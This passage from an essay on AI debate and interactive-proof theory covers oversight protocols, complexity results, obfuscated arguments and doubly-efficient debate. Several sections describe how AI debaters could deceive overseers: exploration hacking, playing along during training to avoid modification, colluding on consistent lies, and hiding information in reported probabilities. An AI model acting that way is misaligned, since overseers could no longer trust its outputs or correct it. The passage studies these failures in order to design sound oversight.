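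The table shows why both requirements are necessary. If Bob had unlimited computing power, he would find the flaw in the obscure lie, and the lie's payoff against a challenge would drop to −1. The only equilibrium would then be for Alice to tell the truth and Bob to challenge, so the game would meet the honesty requirement. A Bob with realistic computing power can't find the flaw, so the obscure lie earns a draw and the game fails the efficiency requirement. Buhl and colleagues describe the same weakness in classic debate protocols, where a dishonest debater can force a draw with an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

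Buhl and colleagues explain the honesty requirement by adding that no dishonest answer should give a debater a higher reward. Taken alone, this condition would be too weak, because the obscure lie in the table meets it by earning no more than the truth. The safety argument needs a stricter condition, which is one of its four main claims: in every approximate global equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. Another claim is that training has reached such an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues do not think that anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, though they expect better techniques to help.

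### Provers with other aims

If honesty is defined as the best-rewarded strategy, what counts as honest depends on who sets the rewards. The engineer reports 0.7 under the quadratic rule and claims certainty under the linear rule, although she is pursuing her own reward in both cases. If a debate judge prefers confident answers, bluffing is the best-rewarded strategy and so counts as honest. A model that bluffs is then pursuing its reward, just as an honest model would under better rules.

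*Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) studies rational proofs in which the verifier, who pays the prover, may also break the rules to pay less. In the counting protocol, a verifier could wait for the prover's report and then choose whichever assignment makes the payment smallest. If the verifier can find both satisfying and unsatisfying assignments, a prover that expects this should report that half of all assignments satisfy the formula, whatever the true count. That report guarantees a payment of 1.5, and any other report guarantees less.

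A more serious difficulty is that the prover may want something other than the payment. Suppose a contractor secretly gives the engineer 0.2 times whatever probability she reports. If she raises her report from 0.7 to 0.8, she loses 0.01 under the quadratic rule and gains 0.02 from the contractor. The verifier can shrink this distortion by paying more. If it multiplies its payments by ten, her best report is 0.71. Paying more doesn't help much when the reward gap is 10⁻⁶⁰, because almost any outside interest would outweigh it. It also fails if the prover doesn't value the payment at all.

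One reply, available for AI systems but not for the engineer, is that the developer can change what the prover aims at. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, even if reward was not already the model's goal. The UK AISI agenda likewise notes that, unlike in most economic models, training can modify an AI system's utility function in response to what the system does.

This reply is strong, but training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. If Bob never challenges, Alice earns 1 in every row of the table and has no incentive to prefer the truth to even a crude lie. Bob may have failed to discover challenging, or he may be avoiding it on purpose. Buhl and colleagues call deliberate avoidance exploration hacking, which is when a model holds back from a high-reward strategy so that training will not reinforce it. As one check, they suggest freezing Alice, training Bob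 further against her, and seeing whether her reward falls. If it doesn't, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably, but they consider it more tractable than detecting hidden aims because it concerns performance on a clearly defined objective.

A model may also earn the full reward without aiming at it. The UK AISI agenda points out that a system aware of being trained may try to avoid being modified. If it plays the best-rewarded strategy for that reason, it earns the same reward as a model that does aim at it, and by this definition both are honest during training. They may behave differently once the rewards stop. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the training while the system is in use, since a model that has reached equilibrium will not necessarily stay there.

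## Two competing provers and the original debate theorem

Irving and colleagues proved that if training made both debaters play optimally, debate could settle every problem in the class PSPACE, even though the judge can run only short computations. Such debates cannot settle any problem outside PSPACE, so theorists write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

### Problems that need little memory

A problem belongs to PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that stays below some fixed power of the input length. There is no separate limit on time, but a computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, and it would loop forever if it returned to an earlier one. A computation that finishes therefore takes at most 2ⁿ steps, which for 100 bits is more than 10³⁰.

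All of NP lies in PSPACE, because a computer can try every possible certificate one at a time, reusing the same memory. PSPACE also contains the problems of playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns and of counting exactly how many primes lie below a huge number.

Irving and colleagues build up to PSPACE by adding turns to a debate. A judge working alone can settle problems in P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. If Alice may offer one piece of evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP. If Bob may then reply, Alice needs a statement that wins against every possible reply. Claims of this "there exists, for all" form make up a class that most computer scientists believe is larger than NP. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

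### A debate about a small formula

Let φ(x, y, z) be the formula "x or y is true, and exactly one of y and z is true". Alice claims that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes φ true. To debate this, Alice chooses x, then Bob chooses y, then Alice chooses z. The judge evaluates φ at these values, and Alice wins if it is true.

| Alice's x | Bob's y | Alice's winning z |
|---|---|---|
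| true | true | false |
| true | false | true |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | none |

Alice should begin with "true". Whatever Bob then picks for y, she picks the opposite for z and wins. If she begins with "false", Bob also answers "false" and she has lost.

Now suppose Alice makes the stronger claim that some x and z make φ true for every y. She has to choose z before she sees y, so Bob can make φ false by copying her choice of z. The claim is therefore false, and Bob can win however Alice plays.

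Any formula of this type, however long, is true exactly when Alice can force a win, because both mean that Alice has a move such that, for every reply, she has another move, and so on. The proof by Irving and colleagues combines this fact with the textbook theorem that a computer can quickly rewrite any problem in PSPACE as such a formula.

The rewriting works by repeated halving. Suppose Alice claims that a computer in state S will be in state T after 1,024 steps. She names the state it will be in after 512 steps, and Bob picks the half of the computation he wants to dispute. After ten rounds they are down to a single step, which the judge can check. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes only 100 rounds. If Alice's claim is true, she can name the true midpoint each time, which makes her claims about both halves true. If it is false, at least one of those claims must be false whatever midpoint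 she names, so Bob can always pick a false one.

Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to split her count between 0–7 and 8–15, and she says four and three. Bob disputes the three, since the four is right. Alice splits it into one for 8–11 and two for 12–15, and Bob disputes the two. She then claims one prime among 12 and 13 and another among 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second claim, so Alice has to name the prime. She names 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 · 5. The judge has only had to check a few additions and test one number.

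Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE because a computer can work out who wins by trying every possible line of play, one after another. This may take exponential time, but the computer only has to store the line it is exploring.

### Earlier games between provers

This equivalence is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. At an existential branch, it accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch, only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory. If Alice chooses at the existential branches and Bob at the universal ones, the computation becomes a debate. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI systems on such a game, with a person as the judge.

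In *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, Kol and Raz (2014) credit Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz with the first interactive proofs between competing provers. In that model, the verifier tosses coins and talks to each prover in private. Feige and Kilian showed that one round of private questions is enough for PSPACE, and that polynomially many rounds decide exactly EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The debates of Irving and colleagues are public, which keeps them within PSPACE.

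The voter's power to decide problems also depends on what the provers know about each other. Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995), in *Alternation in Interaction*, imagine a voter who questions a Republican and a Democrat separately, after the Republican has stolen the Democrat's briefing book and learned the whole strategy. The voter can still decide every problem in a class believed to be larger than PSPACE. In a scaled-down version with few coin tosses and short answers, she can decide the problems in NP, but only those in P if the two politicians may randomise their strategies.

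*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that one can treat any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it, but that few problems take this form by default. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and do not expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE.

### Why human judgement calls for a second prover

Shamir's theorem of 1992 shows that a single prover can convince a verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. A second prover may still be useful, because Shamir's proof requires the verifier to use the formula's internal structure in a way its authors never intended. The technique, arithmetisation, comes from Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian's protocol for EXP also uses it.

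The simplest case is a claim about how many assignments make φ true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), "exactly one of y and z" becomes y + z − 2yz, and φ becomes the product of these two expressions, P(x, y, z). The correct count is 3, but suppose the prover claims 4.

The verifier asks for the sum of P over all four choices of y and z, as a formula in x. The correct formula is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1 + 2 = 3. To support its false total of 4, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 1 + 3 = 4. The verifier then picks a random value for x, say 37. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the prover almost certainly has to defend another false claim, here that the sum is 75 when it is 38. They treat y and z in the same way, and the verifier finally computes P at a single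 point such as (37, 5, 62). In the real protocol, everyone calculates modulo a large prime. Shamir's proof extends this method to "there exists" and "for all".

The final step fails if φ includes a question that a person must answer. A person can judge whether a contract is fair to a tenant with a pet (1) or without a pet (0), but not to a tenant whose value is 37.

A different argument shows that no single-prover proof, not just this one, can work for every human-judgement oracle. Suppose Alice claims that a person would judge the contract fair in all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of 100 yes-or-no circumstances. If this is true, an honest Alice must be able to convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. Now change the person's verdict on one combination, chosen at random, so that the claim is false. Alice can send the same messages as before. A verifier that asks the person a million questions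 has less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of asking about that combination, and otherwise the conversation looks the same. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one, which violates soundness.

A second prover, Bob, solves this by naming the exceptional combination, which the judge then asks the person about. The single-prover protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* don't have this problem because they only cover robust computations, where one unusual answer can't change the output.

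### The relativisation test

A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can consult the same black box, whatever that box contains. DEBATE = PSPACE relativises because the judge evaluates φ only once, on the actual values the debaters chose, so φ may include questions to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that both Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check a specially encoded proof by reading three random bits, are false in the presence of a black box.

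Geoffrey Irving has turned this into a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. He argues that we can ask people questions but cannot write them down as a circuit, let alone evaluate that circuit at inputs other than 0 and 1, as arithmetisation requires. By this standard, arithmetisation is of little use for human oversight. Cross-examination, a form of debate that Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020, meets the standard. It lets a debater question copies of the opponent that cannot see one another's answers, and with perfect play it solves problems believed to be well beyond the reach of ordinary debate.

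Irving calls the rule a heuristic. He has no exact definition of a "non-relativising result", and he would welcome an application that broke the rule, because non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule also does not apply when a formal verifier is available, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. If a language model serves as the judge, its code is not a black box, but a proof that exploited the code would establish what the model approves of, which is only useful if the model judges as people do.

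Irving's main caveat is that relativising is necessary but not sufficient. A shared black-box oracle represents human intuition and its limits, but he thinks a second oracle is needed to represent the limits of the machines' own intuition. The original debate theorem relativises, but it assumes computationally unlimited debaters and can fail when the debaters are limited.

### How much the judge has to read

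The theorem lets the judge read the whole debate, which may be very long. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of it the judge needs to read. They count every bit the judge reads from either the input or the debate, and give the debaters unlimited computing power.

Suppose a circuit of 1,024 gates computes the answer, and each gate combines two bits into one. Alice, who argues for yes, writes down the output of every gate. If the true answer is no, she must either show a final output of 0 or state at least one output that does not follow from the gate's inputs. Bob writes the ten-bit address of the faulty gate. The judge reads the address, the gate's stated output and its two inputs, 13 bits in total. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits.

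The same trick shortens any debate. The debaters first argue as usual, then Alice writes out the computation the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob points to one faulty step. Since that computation has polynomial size, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits for an input of n bits, meaning at most a constant times log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the computer also gets a short advice string for each input length.

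No protocol can do much better. The judge may choose each position based on the bits already read, so there is one possible first position, at most two second positions, at most four third positions, and so on. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions. If every input bit can affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach all n of them, so ℓ has to exceed log₂ n. Letting the judge toss coins and err a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

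For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is log₂ of a million, the minimum for a question that depends on every bit. The judge in their own protocol would read only 43 bits if the judge's original computation took n² gates, and 63 if it took n³.

An older result looks even better. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues showed in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) that a judge with O(log n) random coins can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The two results are compatible because the older one does not count the work of reading the input. If a person is judging a debate about a long contract, reading the contract may take more work than reading the debate. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable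 Debates* later made debates of the 1995 kind much shorter.

It is less clear how much human time these counts represent. Alice can write out the judge's computation only if she knows how the judge works, and one step of human judgement may involve reading a whole page. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the amount of work changes when the judge is opaque or has to consult human values.

### What it means for the honest debater to win

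Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a valid debate as one in which "the honest prover can always force the correct outcome". Formally, the honest prover is the debater who has the right side of the question and plays a winning strategy. Kol and Raz likewise call a prover "truthful" if it follows its prescribed strategy, and assume that the prover who is right does so. The theorem therefore states that the value of the game, meaning who wins under perfect play, equals L(x). It includes no separate condition for honesty that a debater could meet while being wrong.

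The theorem also does not require individual statements to be true. When Alice sets x to "true" in the formula debate, she is making a move that does not describe anything. If we let the debaters attach a remark to every move and told the judge to ignore the remarks, the winner would stay the same, so the theorem would still hold. Alice could make false remarks and still count as the honest debater.

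Some protocols force the winner to tell the truth, because the opponent could win by disputing a false statement. If Alice correctly claims that there are six primes below 16 but splits the count into five and one, both parts are wrong and Bob can win. This pressure comes from the rules of that game and covers only what the judge checks. It also applies only to Alice, since the rules require Bob to dispute one of her numbers even when all of them are right. In the version that Irving and colleagues propose for training, however, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose among many winning arguments, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

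A debater can also win dishonestly without making a false statement. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. They took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a simple image classifier that acted as the judge, and they could not lie about the pixels. The honest player, meaning the one who named the right digit, won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the judge recognised 59.4% from six random pixels. On the other 11.1%, the dishonest player won by choosing which true pixels to reveal.

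Irving and colleagues say they made debate zero-sum partly because they have "no a priori definition of honesty". If they rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

They do want debaters to be able to admit ignorance, and suggest how this could work in a game that may be too long to finish. Alice claims that nobody can settle the outcome within 100 moves. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out, and if she survives 100 moves she has justified her admission. But her claim is a yes-or-no statement, and a perfect player knows whether it is true. Alice wins because she is right about what can be settled in 100 moves, so the theorem still doesn't cover a debater who is unsure and offers her best guess.

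## Honest provers with limited computing power

The original debate theorem assumes that debaters play perfectly, which can take more computing power than anyone will ever have. The single-prover proof about counting assignments has the same problem, since its honest prover must sum the formula's value over every assignment. A winning honest strategy exists, but no amount of training will produce a model that can run it, whereas making a false claim may take very little computation. A guarantee for real AI systems therefore has to limit how much computation the honest strategy needs.

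### Measuring the honest prover's work

Theorists met this problem when they studied delegation, where a weak computer hands a long calculation to a powerful one that it does not trust. In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, as Chen and colleagues define it, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs faster still, in time roughly proportional to the length of the input. Soundness must still hold against provers with unlimited computing power.

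Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum built such proofs for calculations that many processors can share. Suppose a calculation has a billion steps but would finish in 100 rounds if enough processors worked at once. The verifier's work grows with the input length and the number of rounds, but only with powers of the logarithm of the number of steps. For a billion steps, that logarithm is about 30. The honest prover's work is polynomial in the number of steps. Like the proof of Shamir's theorem, the construction uses arithmetisation, so it fails when some of the steps are questions to a person.

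A stricter measure compares the work of proving an answer with the work of finding it. The prover is limited to polynomial time, except that it can use a black box that answers only whether a given x is in L. This is enough for the graph protocol, because the prover can ask whether H is isomorphic to G₀. It is also enough for proving that some assignment makes a logical formula true. The prover sets the first variable to true and asks whether the remaining variables can be set to make the formula true. If not, it switches the first variable to false. It then does the same for each remaining variable, so finding a full assignment for 100 variables takes 100 questions.

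In *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser show that under a natural assumption about very long computations, NP contains a problem for which no such method works. The prover can use the box to learn that a certificate exists, but can't find one. Finding square roots modulo N, as in the login example, is a plausible everyday case. A box that tells whether X has a square root doesn't obviously help the prover find one, and anyone who could find such roots at will could also factor N. A prover with only this box would always answer correctly but have no way to prove it.

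### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help. At first, dishonest debaters did well by being evasive. The experimenters responded with a fixed structure in which each debater states a set of claims, the opponent objects, and the debate moves to one disputed claim. This repeats until the debate reaches a claim that the judge can settle.

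Barnes and Christiano also had to change how debaters stated probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They replaced this rule with a proper scoring rule and told debaters to maximise their expected score.

Even after all the repairs, a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. In this kind of argument, called an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but only a few steps are flawed and there are too many steps to search.

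Their simplest example concerns prime numbers. In a small version of it, Alice claims that 10,403 is prime. Bob knows that it isn't, because 2ˣ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any odd prime x, but 2¹⁰⁴⁰² leaves a remainder of 9,296 when divided by 10,403. A computer can run this test quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits, but the test does not reveal a factor.

Alice answers that a composite number must have a factor no larger than its square root, here one of the hundred numbers from 2 to 101. She splits these into ten intervals and denies that any of them contains a factor, with one denial for 2 to 11, another for 12 to 21, and so on up to 101. Bob knows that at least one denial is false, but he doesn't know which. When he picks an interval, she splits it into ten single numbers and denies, for each one, that it is a factor.

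With a number this small, Bob can try all the candidates and find that 10,403 = 101 · 103. Barnes and Christiano instead use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. They split the candidates into two ranges that seem equally likely to contain a factor. To win reliably, Bob would have to be able to tell which range Alice was lying about, and if he could always do that, he could narrow the candidates down to a factor in about a thousand rounds.

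Suppose instead that Bob picks at random, each round has q intervals, and only one factor lies in the range. His first pick is the false interval with probability 1/q. If he misses, everything Alice says afterwards is true and she wins. If he hits, exactly one of her next q denials is false, and he again finds it with probability 1/q. After d rounds, he has caught her with probability 1/qᵈ, which is 1/10² for 10,403 and 1/10²⁰ for ten intervals and 20 rounds. A judge would need about qᵈ random checks to have a good chance of catching Alice, which is as much work as checking every candidate.

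Barnes and Christiano describe a version that uses pure logic and does not depend on prime numbers. Alice defends a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. To support any claim X, she can pick a new uncertain statement Y and assert "if Y, then X" and "if (if Y, then X), then X". If X is true, both new claims are true, and if X is false, exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds of doubling she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and an honest Bob can only report that each is about 99.9% likely to be true.

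Alice chooses subclaims that an honest debater might also make, and that have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano built such arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a train on a circular track. At the early branches of these arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

It doesn't help Bob to tell the judge, "I can't find the flaw, but there must be one," because Alice can say the same about a sound argument of his. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely, and another who says there must be one somewhere. Sound arguments can be long and fragile too. When Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments, each already had around 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour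 the honest side on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

They do not think the prime example would defeat a debate, since Bob could explain that checking his primality test is much easier than factoring, and a judge could learn to distrust arguments like Alice's. The physics arguments are harder to rule out as a problem. An expert may sense that an argument is needlessly messy, but if that sense comes from years of solving problems, there may be no short way to justify it to a layperson. It is unclear how common the problem is, because the evidence comes from one kind of question and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

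The obscure lie in the earlier payoff table is an argument of this kind. A perfect Bob would refute it, so the original theorem is still true, but the theorem assumes an honest debater that can factor RSA-2048.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity, a different problem. Suppose Alice says early on that the force on a ball swinging in a circle "does not change". If the debate turns to the force's direction, she says that she meant its strength, and if it turns to strength, she says that she meant direction. Under cross-examination, Bob can put a question to a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made the statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went afterwards, so it can't tell which meaning will turn out to be convenient. If its answer conflicts with what Alice says later, Bob shows the judge both. (For human debaters,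 who can't be copied, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that point answers instead.)

The same device explains why cross-examination is so powerful in theory. Alice can defend a computation too long for anyone to write down, because Bob can ask separate copies of her about any entries and look for two that contradict each other. Alice must be able to compute the entries and Bob must be able to find the contradiction, so the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

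Cross-examination does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it catches a debater only when she contradicts herself. In the prime example, Alice's copies all consistently deny that any interval contains a factor. None of them is hiding the factor, because Alice doesn't know it either.

### Debate with a written-out computation

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different solution, called doubly-efficient debate. Their definition limits both honest debaters to time polynomial in the length of the question, and requires each of them to win, when right, against an opponent with unlimited time. They describe this as a formal version of the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

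In the basic protocol, everyone knows the procedure that settles the question. It has T steps, some of which are questions to the human-judgement oracle. As in the debate about the circuit of 1,024 gates, Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one faulty step for the verifier to redo. Bob can find a faulty step by running the procedure himself and comparing results. If the step is a judgement, the verifier redoes it by asking a person one question.

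Each honest debater therefore runs the procedure once, which takes about T · log T operations, including the bookkeeping. The verifier's work is proportional to the length of one question times log T. If a contract requires 10,000 judgements, the debaters predict all 10,000 and a person makes one. The protocol counts as cross-examination because the verifier may look up single entries without reading the whole record.

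Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the older halving game becomes feasible for computations of reasonable length. If a computation has a million steps, honest Alice can run it once, record the states, and give the true midpoint whenever the game requires one.

### When people disagree

Real people do not all give the same answer, so the main protocol treats each judgement as random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and readers will differ on some of them. The debate has one round for each of the T steps:

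1. Alice states the probability that the step's result will be "yes", given the results so far. For one study she might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and Alice adds the two, dropping the whole part of the sum. If the result is at most 0.75, she records "yes", and otherwise "no".
3. Bob either lets the round stand or stops the debate because the stated probability is wrong.

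If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier adopts the last recorded result. If Bob stops it, the verifier asks many people the disputed question and compares the share who say yes with Alice's number. Bob wins if the two differ by too much, and Alice wins otherwise.

The shared random number prevents either debater from choosing convenient results. It is the sum of a number from each debater, and it is random as long as one of them picks at random and the other can't see that number before picking its own. The debaters obtain the numbers by questioning separate copies of each other, so this step also needs cross-examination.

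The protocol works only if small errors in Alice's probabilities have a small effect on the verdict. Let M be the procedure, O the real oracle, and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, on every input x,

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| ≤ K · (largest difference between O and O′ on any question),

where the difference on a question is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Suppose M picks one passage of a contract at random and adopts a person's verdict on it. Shifting every probability by 0.001 then shifts the outcome by at most 0.001, so K = 1 is enough. Now suppose that M asks about 1,000 passages and approves the contract only if every answer is yes. If each answer is certain to be yes, M always approves, but if each is yes with probability 0.999, it approves only 37% of the time. For this procedure, K has to be about 1,000.

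Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive the rest of the protocol's numbers from K. They set d, a measure of precision unrelated to the depth of an argument, to 150K, rounded up. The verifier rules against Alice if her probability differs by 1/(4d) or more from the share observed in 192 · d² · ln 100 human answers.

| K | d | Tolerance 1/(4d) | Human answers for a disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1/600 | about 20 million |
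| 10 | 1,500 | 1/6,000 | about 2 billion |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 1/600,000 | about 20 trillion |

With K = 1, a stated probability of 75% must match the share of human raters to within about 0.17 percentage points. Smaller errors will usually go unpunished, so Alice can also hide information in the last digits of her numbers.

The factor of 150 comes from the proof, where an error of less than 1/d in every probability changes the verdict's probability by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. The debaters and the verifier work from samples, which adds other small losses. If the procedure outputs yes at least two thirds of the time, honest Alice still wins with probability above 3/5. If it outputs yes at most a third of the time, a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of about 700 debates would bring the chance of a wrong verdict below one in a million.

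Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the amount of human judgement as constant, meaning that it doesn't grow with T, but twenty million answers to a single question is far too many for any real project. They did not look for the smallest constants that work, and they advise readers to trust the constants in the computer-checked version of the proof over the printed ones, which differ. Smaller constants would not remove the dependence on K², however. For the contract with 1,000 passages, settling one dispute would take 20 trillion answers, whereas running the procedure directly would take only 1,000. The protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

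The honest debaters' task is also demanding, because the guarantee holds only if Alice's probabilities are within 1/(8d) of the truth, or 1/1,200 when K = 1. In the proof, the honest strategy achieves this by sampling 192 · d² · log(100T) answers per step, or about 60 million if T is 10,000. These answers are the model's own predictions about people, so producing them takes computing time but no human time. However, their accuracy is limited by the model's knowledge of human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such accuracy may overestimate the abilities of AI systems.

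### The price of writing everything down

Doubly-efficient debate prevents the lie about prime numbers by making Alice write out her whole argument. For 10,403 she would have to list a hundred denials, and Bob could check them all. For RSA-2048 the list would have about 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, so she could never finish it. Bob can search any argument that is short enough for Alice to write.

The same requirement rules out some honest arguments. In their 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes software. It would have to document how and why every single piece of the code works, in such detail that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. In an ordinary recursive debate, it would explain only the parts that its opponent disputed. (Their newer protocol returns to recursion and has Bob put probabilities on Alice's subclaims,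 so that he no longer has to find the false one.)

A polynomial limit can also be impractically large, because n¹⁰⁰ is a polynomial and exceeds 10³⁰ even when n is 2. The model may reach its answer in a few steps that people can't follow, while an explanation they could follow would be too long to write. Barnes and Christiano similarly argue that human experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. They conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, where the prover sends one written proof of polynomial length and the verifier checks it using coin tosses.

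Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their theorems to questions where Alice has to supply part of the answer herself, such as the plan for the caffeine review. She states the plan and argues for it, and the debate then checks her argument step by step. The time limit for honest debaters applies only after they have been given a good plan, so it excludes the time spent finding one. Bellare and Goldwasser's result suggests that finding the plan can be the hard part. A model that can correctly predict that a good plan exists but can't produce one has no honest strategy in this setting.

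Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if people are reliably wrong about some of the questions.

### Doing without the second prover

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues make the more basic objection that debate relies on assumptions that may all be unrealistic. It needs two equally able models with the right incentives to argue against each other, and at least one of them must be truthful. The assumption of truthfulness worries them most, because it depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

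The point about equal abilities is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side needs only enough power to run the procedure and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The point about truthfulness does apply, because the verifier accepts a lying Alice's result if Bob never stops the debate, whereas a sound proof with a single prover doesn't need a second prover to catch lies.

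The contract with one exceptional combination showed that a black box can make any single-prover proof fail. Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) proved that, for almost all black boxes, neither one prover nor several who cooperate and answer separately can establish every true claim of the form "there are no exceptions". Extra provers help with such claims only if they compete. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict either the procedure or the black box.

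Their first condition is robustness, as in the protocol with the fingerprint. They call a procedure ε-robust if its output stays the same when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Wrong answers are harder to count when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a person decides whether a clause is ambiguous, and the answer determines the next five questions. If someone falsifies that answer, the next five questions will change, even if everyone answers them truthfully. This counts as one wrong answer under the definition, because only the first answer was falsified.

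Dependent questions also give the prover a new way to cheat. The verifier checks only a few entries of the prover's record. If the prover could wait to see which entries those are, it might adjust its earlier answers to fit. Chen and colleagues prevent this with checksums, short summaries of each level of the record that the prover sends at the start. No two records close to the correct one have the same checksums, so the prover can't switch between them later.

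The table lists the four protocols. Here n is the length of the input and D is the number of rounds the procedure would take with unlimited processors. In the first two protocols, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^−σ. The entries leave out constant and logarithmic factors, except in the last row.

| Condition | Sound against | Oracle questions | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | every prover | σ/ε | D |
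| ε-robust, questions in m levels of dependence | every prover | mσ/ε | mD |
| ε-robust, with cryptography | provers with polynomial time | 1/ε | constant |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | provers with polynomial time | 1 | log n |

The cryptographic protocol for robust procedures, which uses the short fingerprint of the record, checks 2/ε entries. For a procedure that tolerates 1% of wrong answers, the verifier therefore asks a person 200 questions, however long the record is. The chance of accepting a false claim is proven to be at most one half per run, and 20 runs, with 4,000 questions in total, bring it below one in a million. The randomised debate needs far more, 20 million answers, but the comparison is not quite fair because Chen and colleagues assume that each question has one fixed answer. Under the same assumption, doubly-efficient debate needs only one question.

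It is unclear how many real procedures are robust. Chen and colleagues find the condition natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a verdict that depends on one answer means little. They suggest creating robustness by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But the definition requires robustness on every input, and "approve the contract if most passages are fair" is not robust when only slightly more than half the passages are fair. If 501 of 1,000 passages are fair, one false answer lowers the count to exactly half, and the contract is no longer approved. A useful version would have to exclude such borderline contracts. Chen and colleagues also leave open how to turn redundancy into a general theory.

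The second condition is that the oracle, O, must be a polynomial of low degree that the parties can evaluate on numbers other than 0 and 1. The prover then encodes all its questions in one polynomial, G, and all the answers in another, F. If the answers are right, F(u) equals O(G(u)) for every number u. If even one answer is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at only a tiny fraction of points. The verifier picks a random u, asks the prover for F(u) and G(u), and calls the oracle once. This check will almost certainly detect even one error in a million answers, so the procedure doesn't have to be robust.

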